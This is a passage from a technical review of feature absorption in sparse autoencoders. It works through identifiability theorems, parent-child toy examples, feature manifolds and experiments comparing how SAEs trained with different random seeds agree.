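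#### Why a hierarchy breaks the richness assumption

Nelson and colleagues do not apply the theorem to hierarchies, but a strict hierarchy violates sufficient richness. Suppose an SAE represents a parent and child faithfully, each with its own latent. Every input that activates the child's latent also activates the parent's, so no two inputs can have only the child's latent in common.

Inputs that contain the parent without the child can still determine the parent's atom. But patches that contain the child always share at least the plane spanned by $f_1$ and $f_2$, so their intersection is never a line. We can therefore use this argument to identify the plane, but not the child's direction within it.

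A proof may assume more than its conclusion needs, so it takes an example to show that runs can disagree when an assumption fails. Let the parent's strength vary between 1 and 2 and the child's between 0 and 1, and let other features, perpendicular to both, switch on and off freely. One SAE has atoms along $f_1$ and $f_2$, the other along $f_1$ and $f_1+f_2$. Both reconstruct every input exactly with non-negative activations, use two latents when the child is present, and satisfy approximate RIP and diversity, but their atoms for the child differ. Richness is the only condition that fails, so the theorem needs it here.

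However, the richness assumption applies to the SAE's latents, not the model's features. If the SAE has absorbed the parent completely, the parent's latent is off whenever the child's is on. Two inputs can then share only the "short" latent, so richness can hold. The theorem therefore cannot cover a faithful dictionary for a strict hierarchy, but it could cover a fully absorbed one. It would then guarantee that runs with full absorption agree on the absorbed atoms.

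Nelson and colleagues did not check their own SAEs for absorption. They compared the SAEs on four SAEBench measures, but not on the one for absorption.

### A limit on how often features may meet

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* and find a similar obstacle. They assume that true features generated the activations and ask when the activations determine those features. They list three ambiguities: the order of the features, their scale, and the possibility that a feature is a positive combination of others.

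Their definition of identifiability allows feature splitting. In any rival dictionary, each true feature must be approximately a positive combination of its own group of atoms, with no atom in two groups. A "starts with L" feature that has split into capital and lowercase atoms meets this requirement. Absorption violates it because the atom $f_1+f_2$ contains two features, and because recovering $f_2$ from $f_1$ and $f_1+f_2$ requires subtracting the parent feature, $f_1$, which a positive combination doesn't allow.

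The theorem requires that each input contain only a few features, that features be reasonably strong when present, and that their directions be nearly perpendicular. It also limits co-occurrence. For $n$ features,

$$\rho = \max_{i \ne j} \frac{\text{number of inputs with both } i \text{ and } j}{\text{number of inputs with } i} \;\ll\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

For a child $i$ and its parent $j$ the ratio is 1, so a strict hierarchy violates the condition for every $n$. The merged description doesn't qualify either, because its atoms have a cosine of 0.71 and are far from perpendicular. It does satisfy the limit on co-occurrence, since its two latents never fire together.

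The limit excludes much more than hierarchies. With 16,384 features, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is about 0.8%, so no feature could appear with any particular other feature in even 1% of its occurrences. In ordinary text, features related to the same topic routinely appear together more often than that.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the threshold matters in training. They used 256 artificial features in 48 dimensions, with three active in each input, and an SAE with 2,048 latents. The share of features that the SAE recovered fell sharply as $\rho$ approached $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.06 here. Their training method adjusts each latent's bias to control how often it fires, and they prove that a simplified version recovers all the features under these conditions. The experiment therefore supports the threshold for their method, but it doesn't show where other designs begin to fail, or that they fail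 by absorption.

### Absorption as a place where training gets stuck

None of these theorems mentions absorption. However, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that non-identifiability is "the root cause" of failure modes including absorption, dead latents, and latents that respond to unrelated concepts.

By non-identifiability they mean that many solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, which is the weakest of the three claims. They analyse the squared reconstruction error without a sparsity penalty, and they assume features so rare that one can treat each as if it occurred alone. If $w_d$ is the direction of feature $d$, and $\sigma$ is the activation function, the loss is then zero exactly when

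$$w_d = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,w_d) \quad \text{for every } d.$$

Tang and colleagues note that these equations do not determine the weights uniquely when there are more latents than features. They give an example with four features in which the loss is nearly zero but no learned direction matches a true one.

Their benchmark suggests that a tight sparsity constraint can determine the dictionary when features are independent, although perfect reconstruction alone does not. It has 1,000 independent features in 768 dimensions, each present on 1% of inputs, and SAEs with 16,000 latents. A ReLU SAE recovered none of the features to a cosine similarity of 0.95. A TopK SAE recovered 87% with $k=128$ and all of them with $k=32$. The benchmark has no parent and child features, so it does not test how a sparsity constraint affects them.

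#### What a partial minimum is

To explain absorption specifically, Tang and colleagues look at how training proceeds. If we hold fixed which latents are active for each feature, their loss is convex in the decoder when the encoder is fixed, and convex in the encoder when the decoder is fixed. A *partial minimum* is an encoder-decoder pair whose loss can't be lowered by changing either one alone, though changing both together may still lower it.

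The smallest example is an autoencoder for the single input 1, with one encoder weight $e$, one decoder weight $d$ and the loss $(1-de)^2$. At $e=d=0$ the loss is 1. Changing either weight alone leaves the output at zero, so this point is a partial minimum. But raising both weights slightly lowers the loss, and raising both to 1 brings it to zero. A partial minimum can therefore be a saddle point rather than a local minimum. Gradient descent may spend a long time near such a point and still move away from it.

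Their example of absorption is a "Dog" concept with four breeds. One latent should respond to all four, but in the absorbed pattern it responds to only three, and a separate latent responds to Border Collies. They prove that if some encoder can produce a latent that responds to all four breeds, another encoder can produce the absorbed pattern for at least one breed. They construct the second encoder by weakening the "Dog" latent's encoder row until the breed that least activates the latent falls below the threshold, then adding a latent for that breed.

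This proves that an encoder *can* absorb. The claim that training will stop at such a pattern depends on another theorem. Under that theorem, any achievable pattern has a partial minimum with a positive loss if some latent responds to several features and no feature activates two latents.

As stated, this second theorem is too general. Suppose one latent responds to two perpendicular features with strengths $r_1$ and $r_2$. The features' weights in the loss, $M_1$ and $M_2$, increase with each feature's frequency and strength. For fixed responses, the best decoder column is proportional to $(M_1 r_1, M_2 r_2)$. For a fixed column, the best responses are proportional to its entries. Both conditions can hold with positive responses only if $M_1 = M_2$. If the features are equally strong but one is more common, no partial minimum has this pattern. The published proof fails because it covers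 the encoder's gradient only along the encoder row itself.

Partial minima of this kind exist for features whose directions overlap positively, as those of dog breeds probably do. Positive overlap is the case that matters for hierarchies, so the idea still holds there, but such minima are less common than the paper claims.

#### Whether this explains absorption

The larger difficulty is that the theory gives a parent feature such as "Dog" no direction of its own. "Dog" is only a name for the set of breeds, present whenever one of them is. A healthy "Dog" latent then responds to four features at once, so it too counts as one of the undesirable partial minima. Giving Border Collies their own latent can only lower the best achievable reconstruction error. The theory provides no basis for calling the healthy pattern right and the absorbed one wrong.

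It also does not describe absorption as Chanin and colleagues measured it, where the "short" latent supplies a separate "starts with S" direction. If we add such a direction, the approximation no longer holds. A strict child never occurs alone, so it has zero weight in the simplified loss. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume independent features and that real concepts are often correlated.

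Their account also disagrees with the penalty account about whether better optimisation would remove absorption. If absorption is a poor partial minimum, a solution with a lower loss exists, and better optimisation should find it. If the penalty causes absorption, as in the example with two latents, better optimisation would make the absorption complete. Repeated training runs that get stuck in partial minima could also end with different patterns of absorption, whereas runs that reach a unique optimum would all absorb in the same way.

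The first account depends on the second of the three claims, the one about the objective, but most of the evidence Tang and colleagues give is for the weaker claim about reconstruction. Many sets of features may reconstruct the data perfectly, but this does not imply that training with a sparsity penalty can end at many different solutions.

### Wrong objective or too little data

A defender of the penalty account can therefore object to the word "non-identifiable". The L1 loss for a parent and child has one best solution, and every successful run will find it. An objective with a unique but unwanted solution is misspecified, not underdetermined, and the mistake was choosing a loss that is lower for merged atoms. On this view, the remedy is a better loss, and identifiability is not the issue.

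This is right about the objective, and it rules out the simplest version of the identifiability account, in which chance alone decides how much each run absorbs. But a unique answer does not show that the data determined it. Suppose we predict ice cream sales from two thermometers that always give the same reading. The data don't determine how to divide the weight between them. A penalty on the squared weights makes the answer unique by splitting the weight equally.

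The same holds for $\delta$. The penalty determines which way the atoms move, and because no inputs contain the child alone, even a very small penalty moves them all the way to full absorption.

The objection also assumes that we know which answer is unwanted. For first letters we have some grounds from outside the SAE's training data, because spelling labels supply a direction for "starts with S" and ablations show that the model uses it. A loss that penalised overlap between atoms would select $f_1$ and $f_2$ just as firmly as L1 selects $f_1$ and $f_1+f_2$, and both pairs would fit the activations equally well. The remedy that Tang and colleagues propose, which ties some latents to directions known in advance, adds outside information of this kind. For a concept without labels, replacing the objective changes the dictionary, but we would still need a reason to believe that the new one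 describes the model better.

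## How a subspace shared by parent and child can be divided

Most of the examples so far gave each feature a fixed strength. In a language model, "starts with S" may be strong on one token and weak on another, and this variation changes how much the sparsity penalty can determine about the feature basis. The plane spanned by one parent feature and one child feature is enough to show why. The calculations about this plane, and the later ones about a circle, are original to this reference.

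### Exact reconstruction with varying strengths

As before, the parent's atom lies along $f_1$ and the child's atom along $f_2 + \delta f_1$. Child inputs are now $a f_1 + b f_2$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive and vary from input to input. With unit-length atoms, exact reconstruction requires the parent's latent to fire at $a - \delta b$ and the child's at $b\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. Latents can't be negative, so $\delta$ can't exceed $m$, the smallest ratio $a/b$ in the data.

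For every $\delta$ below $m$, both latents are active on every child input, so L0, the number of active latents, is 2 for all these dictionaries and can't distinguish them. For example, let $b$ be 1 and let $a$ vary uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5, so that $m = 0.5$. The child's atom can then lie at any angle to the parent's from 63 degrees to just short of 180. Separate atoms, at 90 degrees, have the same L0 as the rest.

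An L1 penalty does distinguish them. Its cost on a child input is

$$a - \delta b + b\sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls as $\delta$ grows, for any $a$ and $b$. In the example, the average cost is 2.00 with separate atoms and 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$, where exact reconstruction sets the limit. The parent's latent is still on for almost every child input there, but at half its proper strength on average. The original absorption rate would find almost nothing, while the graded score would average 0.55. Chanin and colleagues saw the same kind of partial absorption in their toy run with varying strengths.

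If the child sometimes occurred with almost no parent, $m$ would be close to zero, and the L1 penalty would be lowest with separate parent and child atoms. The penalty is lowest for the narrowest wedge that contains the data, and it leads to merging only because a hierarchy makes that wedge narrower than the one between the parent and child directions.

### A price per latent when some error is allowed

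Training a real SAE allows some reconstruction error, which partly breaks the tie under L0. If $b$ is still 1 and $a$ has mean 1 and variance $s^2$, a single merged latent along $f_1 + f_2$ reconstructs the input $a f_1 + f_2$ with a squared error of $(a-1)^2/2$, which averages $s^2/2$. Using two latents removes this error but requires one more active latent. If the parent's latent had to be on for all child inputs or off for all of them, it would be off whenever the L0 penalty per active latent exceeded about $s^2/2$.

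However, an SAE can activate different atoms for different inputs, so the change is gradual. For the example with $a$ between 0.5 and 1.5, $s^2/2$ is about 0.042. The table shows which $\delta$ gives the lowest loss at several values of the sparsity penalty. The parent's atom is fixed along $f_1$, and each input has its optimal code.

| Price per active latent | Best $\delta$ | Child inputs on which the parent's latent is off |
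|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.54 | 7% |
| 0.01 | 0.62 | 24% |
| 0.04 | 0.78 | 53% |
| 0.11 | 1.04 | 100% |

At the lowest sparsity penalty, the best $\delta$ reduces the loss on child inputs by only about 2% compared with separate atoms, a preference weak enough that other influences on training could override it. At the highest penalty, absorption is complete.

Which explanation of absorption applies therefore depends on the penalty and on how much the strengths vary. An L1 penalty favours absorption however much they vary. An L0 penalty determines how the subspace is divided when the strengths vary little, but barely constrains the division when they vary a lot and the penalty's coefficient is small. In a TopK SAE, the error that a freed latent could remove elsewhere acts as this coefficient, and it is zero if k is larger than the number of latents needed.

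This may help explain why the clearest cases of absorption involve latents for single words. The Gemma Scope SAEs, where Chanin and colleagues found the "short" latent, have an L0 penalty. "Starts with S" probably has nearly the same strength every time the word "short" appears, at least in an early layer, so one merged latent loses little accuracy. A broad child such as "adjective that starts with S" covers many words, and its parent's strength would vary more, so we would expect partial absorption or none. This prediction still needs to be tested on real activations.

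### The missing ray

The same result can be stated geometrically. A *stratified* space is made of pieces of different dimensions joined together, called *strata*. The activations in the example have three strata: the origin, where neither feature is present; a ray along $f_1$, for inputs with only the parent; and a flat two-dimensional wedge, for the child inputs.

An exact code generally needs one active latent per dimension of the stratum. On the wedge it needs two, and any two atoms whose own wedge covers the data will do. The ray is more informative, because a code with one active latent is possible there only if an atom lies along the ray. The parent-only inputs therefore fix the parent's atom. A ray along $f_2$ would fix the child's atom in the same way, but the data don't contain one, since the child never occurs alone. (The uniqueness theorem of Nelson and colleagues breaks down on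 a faithful dictionary for the same reason.)

If the strengths don't vary, the wedge collapses to a ray along $f_1 + f_2$. A procedure that looks for rays will then find one for "starts with S" and one for "starts with S and is short", but it cannot identify the second as a sum.

The same problem arose long before SAEs in non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which represents data such as images as sums of parts with non-negative weights. An SAE decoder also uses non-negative weights, but NMF requires the parts to be non-negative too. Donoho and Stodden study the geometry of the problem in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* A set of parts explains the data if every data point lies in the cone that the parts generate. Any cone that encloses this one also contains the data, so non-negative weights alone allow infinitely many answers. Requiring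 non-negative parts helps only if some data points lie on the boundary, where some part is absent.

Their theorem covers images made of several parts, each of which can take several positions. It has two main conditions:

- *Separability*: for each part in each position, some pixel is on only when that part is in that position.
- *Complete factorial sampling*: the data include every combination of positions.

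Under these conditions, the factorisation recovers the true parts, up to order and scale. *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2016) restates the theorem and adds a missing condition, that each part must have more than two positions.

Donoho and Stodden tested this on 256 images of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions. The factorisation found all 16 combinations of limb and position. But every image contained the same torso, which violated the conditions, and faint copies of it appeared in several of the recovered limbs.

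The torso is like a parent feature because no limb ever appears without it. The limb components included parts of the torso, in unequal amounts, even though the factorisation, as the paper defines it, has no sparsity penalty. One would expect this uneven leakage if the data leave the division open and the details of training settle it. The comparison with a language model is loose because the torso never appears without limbs, whereas "starts with S" does appear without "short".

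Later work uses "separability" for a condition on the data points instead of the pixels. According to *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025), this condition comes from hyperspectral image analysis, where it is called the pure-pixel assumption. It requires that, for each component, at least one sample contains only that component. This version matches the missing ray, since the parent has pure samples but the child has none.

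A weaker alternative, the *sufficiently scattered condition*, requires only that the codes spread widely enough to contain a certain round cone. *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions* (2025) notes that the two conditions coincide when there are at most two components. For one parent and one child, therefore, the weaker condition also requires child-only inputs.

When pure samples exist, the outermost rays of the data are the true components, so the L1 penalty, which selects the narrowest wedge around the data, would recover them. In a hierarchy, the same selection rule places the child's atom at the edge of the child inputs, along $f_2 + m f_1$.

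### Do language models have strata?

The two-feature example is stratified by construction, but a language model's vectors may not be. This has to be tested empirically, and the best evidence concerns only the model's input.

The *manifold hypothesis* is that data lie on a smooth surface with the same dimension everywhere. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested it in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, using the input embeddings of four models. An input embedding is the fixed vector that a model stores for a token. They counted how many other tokens lie within a distance $r$ of a given token. On a smooth surface of dimension $D$, this number grows roughly as $r^D$, so a plot of its logarithm against $\log r$ is roughly a straight line with slope $D$. A significant change of slope at small distances is evidence against the hypothesis at that token.

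The hypothesis failed at 68 of about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2, 54 of about 50,000 in Pythia-6.9B, 33 of about 32,000 in Llemma-7B, and 40 of about 32,000 in Mistral-7B. The smallest corrected p-values were between about $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$. The estimated dimension also varies widely from token to token. In Mistral-7B, a quarter of the small-scale estimates are 9 or less and another quarter are 220 or more.

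This is good evidence that the embeddings don't form one smooth surface with gentle curvature, but much weaker evidence for strata of the kind that matters here. The test rejects at about one token in a thousand, and as Robinson and colleagues stress, a rejection does not show what kind of irregularity is present. Sharp curvature could also cause a rejection. In GPT-2, the irregular tokens are those that can only begin a word, which suggests that the irregularity has more to do with how tokens are formed than with concepts. SAEs usually work on activations from later layers, where context has changed the vectors. Robinson and colleagues prove that irregularities can persist into the model's output under certain conditions, but they did not run the test on later-layer activations.

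Two other papers study later layers with weaker methods. In *Unraveling the Localized Latents*, Li and Sarwate (2025) fitted a mixture of small dictionaries to final-layer embeddings of texts from six sources and reported strata with dimensions from 2 to 16. But they fixed the number of strata at five in advance, so the method would have returned five for any data. They measured dimension as the number of principal components needed to cover 75% of the variance, so the dimensions depend on that cut-off.

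Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, added noise to the residual stream, which changed the rank of a matrix built from the SAE's latents by 57% to 142%, depending on the model. They concluded that the latents are stratified. But noise also changes which latents fire, which could change the rank whether or not the model's activations have strata.

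Even firm evidence of strata would not settle the main question, because independent features also produce a stratified space. That space has a ray for each feature, and the rays determine every atom. For absorption, the answer depends on which rays are missing.

### Features with more than one dimension

Some concepts may not have a single direction. Several studies have found, for example, that the days of the week are arranged in a loop inside language models. For a feature like this, the data can leave the choice of atoms undetermined, whatever sparsity penalty is used.

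Suppose a feature takes values spread evenly around a unit circle. If four atoms point in both directions along two perpendicular axes, almost every point on the circle activates two latents, and the average L1 norm of the activations is $4/\pi$, or about 1.27. Rotating all four atoms by the same angle leaves the average reconstruction error, L0 and L1 unchanged. The training objective therefore has infinitely many equally good solutions, and nothing in it makes separate runs converge on the same one. A parent and child don't have this symmetry, so L1 could determine how their subspace is divided. Strictly speaking, the seven days of the week don't have it either, because they form seven clusters on the loop, and an SAE can reduce total activation by placing an atom at each.

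More atoms make the code cheaper. With $n$ evenly spaced atoms, the average L1 cost on the circle is

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n},$$

which is 1.27 for 4 atoms, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. Each atom then covers a short arc, so the latents *tile* the circle. The saving soon becomes small, but it never quite stops.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty tile a circle, and that adding latents kept reducing the loss slightly until the circle had dozens. They worried that a wide SAE might use its latents to tile common feature manifolds (features whose values lie on a curve or surface) instead of learning rare features. In one simulation with a single feature manifold and many ordinary features, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

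However, when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs did not tile, and the loss stopped improving early. The L1 penalty can't be the reason, because a code with an atom along each direction would still have the lowest penalty. The encoder is a more likely reason. To fire only on a short arc, a latent needs a negative bias that cancels its response elsewhere, and a bias that works at one distance from the centre is wrong at another. Michaud and colleagues consider varying distances plausible for real features and leave open whether real SAEs waste latents by tiling. They also point out that absorption violates their model's assumption that each latent belongs to one feature.

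#### Measurements on Llama

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied the same question in a language model. They distinguish three outcomes:

- *Capture*: a small, fixed group of atoms spans the feature's subspace, and the SAE uses that group for every value of the feature.
- *Shattering*: different atoms cover different stretches, with little overlap.
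- *Dilution*: many atoms overlap, and no compact group accounts for the whole.

Capture is indifferent to the choice of axes, since any group that spans the subspace qualifies.

On artificial mixtures of circles, spheres and other shapes, TopK SAEs came closest to capture at an intermediate $k$ of about 4. They shattered the shapes when $k$ was lower and diluted them when it was higher. Bhalla and colleagues also tested five SAE designs, including L1, JumpReLU and BatchTopK, on a real model, using layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. For each concept, such as years, colours or temperature, they picked latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The variance explained levelled off only after they had picked many more latents than the concept's subspace has dimensions, which they interpret as dilution.

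Some excess of atoms over dimensions is unavoidable, because a loop around the origin lies in a plane but takes at least three atoms to cover with non-negative activations. The latents show more than this excess, however. On the years, some fired every ten years, following the last digit, while others followed the decade. The model's behaviour also depends on the shape. Moving an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" examples changed the output smoothly.

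Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SAEs trained on the same data learn different latents because many tilings describe the same surface equally well. The circle calculation supports this in principle, but in their main experiments they examined how SAEs divide a surface, not whether two runs divide it differently.

These surfaces are probably common enough to matter for the SAEs in which researchers have measured absorption. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of Gemma-2-2B and 9B. The estimated dimension and curvature of a layer's activations helped predict how quickly reconstruction improved with SAE width, even after accounting for the layer's depth. This result is about how well SAEs reconstruct activations, and is little evidence of how they divide a subspace.

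#### When tiling looks like absorption

The loop formed by the days of the week may not be centred on the origin. In that case, its centre $c$ is common to all seven days and acts as the parent feature "is a day of the week", while the position on the loop identifies the day. Latents that tile the loop must reconstruct both $c$ and the position, so each has a component along the parent's direction.

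A graded absorption score would count that as absorption wherever the SAE also has a general "weekday" latent that contributes less than its share. Dalili and Mahdavi's high mean scores on families such as weekdays and colours may partly reflect this. If the general latent doesn't fire, that is a failure for someone who wants a weekday detector. But if the model represents the days as points on one surface, "the weekday feature" and "the Wednesday feature" were never separate directions, so the score compares the SAE with a division that the model doesn't have.

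Mutual exclusion doesn't distinguish shattering from absorption either. Bhalla and colleagues group latents by whether they fire together more or less often than expected from their individual firing rates. Latents that shatter a surface fire together much less often than expected, but so do a parent's latent and the child's latent that has absorbed it.

### A phase boundary for a different event

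One recent paper gives a formula for when absorption should occur, but it uses the word for something else. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family such as fruit, with children such as apple, banana and pear. The parent has a unit direction $v$. Each child adds its own perpendicular direction $r_i$ with strength $\alpha$, so its vector is $v + \alpha r_i$. With $k$ children present at once, the activation is

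$$x = k v + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} r_i,$$

where $S$ is the set of children present. They compare two ways to encode it, with a price $\lambda$ per active latent:

- One latent per child, with atoms $v + \alpha r_i$. Reconstruction is exact, and the cost is $\lambda k$.
- A single latent for the parent, with atom $v$. The children's own parts are lost, and the cost is $\alpha^2 k + \lambda$.

The parent alone is cheaper when $\alpha^2 k + \lambda \le \lambda k$, which gives the boundary

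$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, for instance, the boundary is at 0.5 for two active children and 0.375 for three.

Zhang and colleagues call the second option absorption, because the children collapse into a shared family direction. Chanin and colleagues use the term differently, for cases where the child's latent remains and the parent's stops firing. Zhang and colleagues' "child coding" is closer to this. Each atom $v + \alpha r_i$ already contains the parent's full direction, so an SAE that uses these atoms has absorbed the parent on every child input. Separate atoms for $v$ and each $r_i$ would incur a penalty of $\lambda(k+1)$, because they always require one more latent than child coding. The theorem does not include this option in its comparison.

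The formula also has no boundary at $k = 1$, where one latent per child always gives a lower loss. First letters are a case of $k = 1$, because a token can't be both the word "short" and the word "small". According to an appendix to the paper, the theorem doesn't predict the kind of absorption that Chanin and colleagues measured.

The formula has mixed support as a prediction of the event it describes. It matched all 30 artificial settings within 15%, but that check compared the losses of the two options directly, so agreement was nearly guaranteed. Trained TopK SAEs came within one step of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 settings.

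For Pythia-160M, Zhang and colleagues preregistered a prediction that the estimated boundary would have a correlation of −0.6 or lower with a measure of how often one latent dominates a family, but the correlation was +0.41. They then developed a measure of how much more closely the SAE's atoms match the family's direction than the children's directions. After they controlled for family size, its correlation with the predicted order was −0.681 at layer 6 and −0.933 at layer 11. They kept the procedure unchanged and applied it to new families, where the correlations were −0.605 and −0.914. The effect did not appear in groups of unrelated words.

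The second measure's result replicated on new families, but it is less clear how much evidence this provides about the boundary. An ordinary family has no fixed number of active children, so the estimate for the registered test used family size in place of $k$. With family size held constant, this estimate varies only with $\alpha^2$, the spread of the children around their shared direction. The correlation may therefore show only that SAEs represent tight families differently from loose ones, not that the penalty per latent is the cause. The two layers also needed different definitions of the family's direction.

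In a final experiment, Zhang and colleagues added directions to the activations at layer 6 and measured the model's preference for the parent category. Adding either the parent's direction or a child's direction raised this preference by a median of 0.0523, while random directions had almost no effect. They conclude that the effect belongs to the family's subspace and not to any one atom in it. Equal effects are unsurprising, however, if a child's direction includes the parent's, as in their model. To separate the effects of the two directions, they would have to remove the parent's direction from the child's before adding the child's, which they leave for later work.

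## Testing which explanation holds in a trained autoencoder

A "short" latent that contains the "starts with S" direction is compatible with both explanations of absorption. They differ in what should happen when the SAE is retrained with a new random seed, the number that determines its starting weights. The table also includes Tang and colleagues' proposal that training gets stuck at a solution worse than the best available.

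| Observation | The penalty drives absorption | The objective leaves the division open | Training gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent-child pairs that show absorption under new seeds | The same pairs | Different pairs | Different pairs |
| Loss of those runs | Equal | Equal | Often unequal |
| Effect of a stronger sparsity penalty | More absorption | No fixed trend | No fixed trend |
| Effect of more inputs with the child alone | Less absorption | Runs agree more | No fixed trend |
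| Effect of longer training | More complete absorption | Runs still differ | Runs agree more |

These are pure cases, and which one applies may depend on the SAE's design. By the earlier calculations, results from an L1 SAE should match the penalty column, while those from a TopK SAE with more active latents than necessary should match the open column.

In existing results on Gemma models, absorption falls as L0 rises, as the penalty column predicts, but on GPT-2 Small the mean absorption score rises. Chanin and colleagues changed how often features occur together, but only in artificial data. Dorrell found no strict hierarchies among the more frequent latents of an L1 SAE on GPT-2 Small. This also fits the penalty column, but testing one SAE can't show what training with another seed would produce. Most of what we know about seeds concerns latents in general.

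### Retraining with a new seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Each had about 32,000 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, to match the latents once by encoder row and once by decoder column. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. When they trained seven more SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared 30%.

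Many of the unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One fires on articles and other common words in legal language, and its written description predicts its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other run fires on punctuation and short connecting words, and the two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.27.

Agreement between runs fell when the SAE had more latents or a larger $k$, and rose with longer training. Agreement can be high for very small dictionaries. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), an average of 93% of latents matched across five SAEs with 15 latents each.

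Paulo and Belrose argue from these trends that absorption is not the main cause of seed dependence. They cite SAEBench's finding that absorption becomes more common as L0 falls and as training continues, whereas both changes increased agreement between their own runs. Only width affects absorption and seed dependence in the same direction. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs, though they note that researchers have mostly used the measure on the residual stream and that it may not suit MLP outputs. Their argument that most of the disagreement has other causes is convincing, but absorption could still vary from seed to seed and account for a small part of it.

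#### A more optimistic result

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should routinely measure agreement between runs and that high agreement is attainable. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on the residual stream at layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with three runs per configuration. They paired the decoder columns of two runs one to one and averaged the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. For TopK SAEs, the average was about 0.80.

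This conflicts less with the 42% than it seems to, because the 0.80 is an average cosine and the 42% is the share of latents that pass a threshold. Song and colleagues also compared only decoders and used half as many latents. Most importantly, they tried several settings for each design and kept the one with the highest agreement. The 0.80 therefore shows what tuning for agreement can achieve, and is a poor estimate for an SAE tuned for reconstruction.

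Results still conflict on whether TopK or L1 SAEs agree more across seeds. Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs agreed more than standard L1 SAEs, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite on GPT-2, even at equal sparsity. Rare latents may explain part of this conflict. In the TopK SAEs on Pythia, the average cosine rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent. The L1 SAE had more latents in the rarest group, which could lower its average even if its other latents agreed well.

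#### Ninety-six seeds

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 latents. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a latent whose cosine similarity to it was 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% did. They then compared designs at the same dictionary size.

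| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

L1 gives the best agreement here but reconstructs worse. Reconstruction quality alone doesn't explain the difference, because the L1 SAE with an L0 of 91 and the TopK SAE with an L0 of 32 explain almost the same variance, yet the L1 SAE has about a ninth as many unstable latents. In the TopK SAEs, a larger $k$ makes more latents unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues attribute this to a looser constraint, which lets the seed determine more of the result. These results resemble the predictions calculated for one parent and one child, where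 L1 always determines how to divide the plane and a large $k$ doesn't. The resemblance is encouraging, but the experiment did not isolate parent and child features.

The share of unstable latents falls early in training and then levels off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. Undertraining therefore can't be the whole cause, although different runs could still be stuck in different local optima.

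The unstable latents of different runs also seem to lie in a similar subspace but point in different directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions spanned by the unstable latents of one run, and these accounted for the unstable latents of other runs nearly as well as for that run's own. The same effect appeared in an experiment on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had unrelated directions and 20 shared a plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 with almost every seed, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

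This is the best evidence so far that chance can determine how trained SAEs divide a shared subspace. It is weaker evidence about absorption, because twenty features in a plane are far more crowded than a parent and child feature that each have their own dimension. Gerasimov and colleagues also say that their mechanism may not explain every unstable latent.

#### Agreement on which latents fire

Absorption concerns when the parent's latent fires. Comparing decoder columns does not measure this, so Nelson and colleagues also compared the active latents. For pairs of their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, the average cosine between matched decoder columns was 0.81, close to the figure from Song and colleagues. The intersection over union of the active latents (the number active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one) was only 0.40. With 40 latents active in each run, roughly 23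 match.

The other 17 latents are probably among the weaker ones. If every active latent were equally strong and the matched ones had identical activations, the difference between the two codes would be about 93% of a code's length, but Nelson and colleagues measured 49%. Weak latents matter because a parent's latent can be one of them. In the SAE that Chanin and colleagues examined, the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly as the "starts with S" latent. Under TopK, a weak parent latent may drop out because stronger latents take all k places, even if no other latent supplies its direction.

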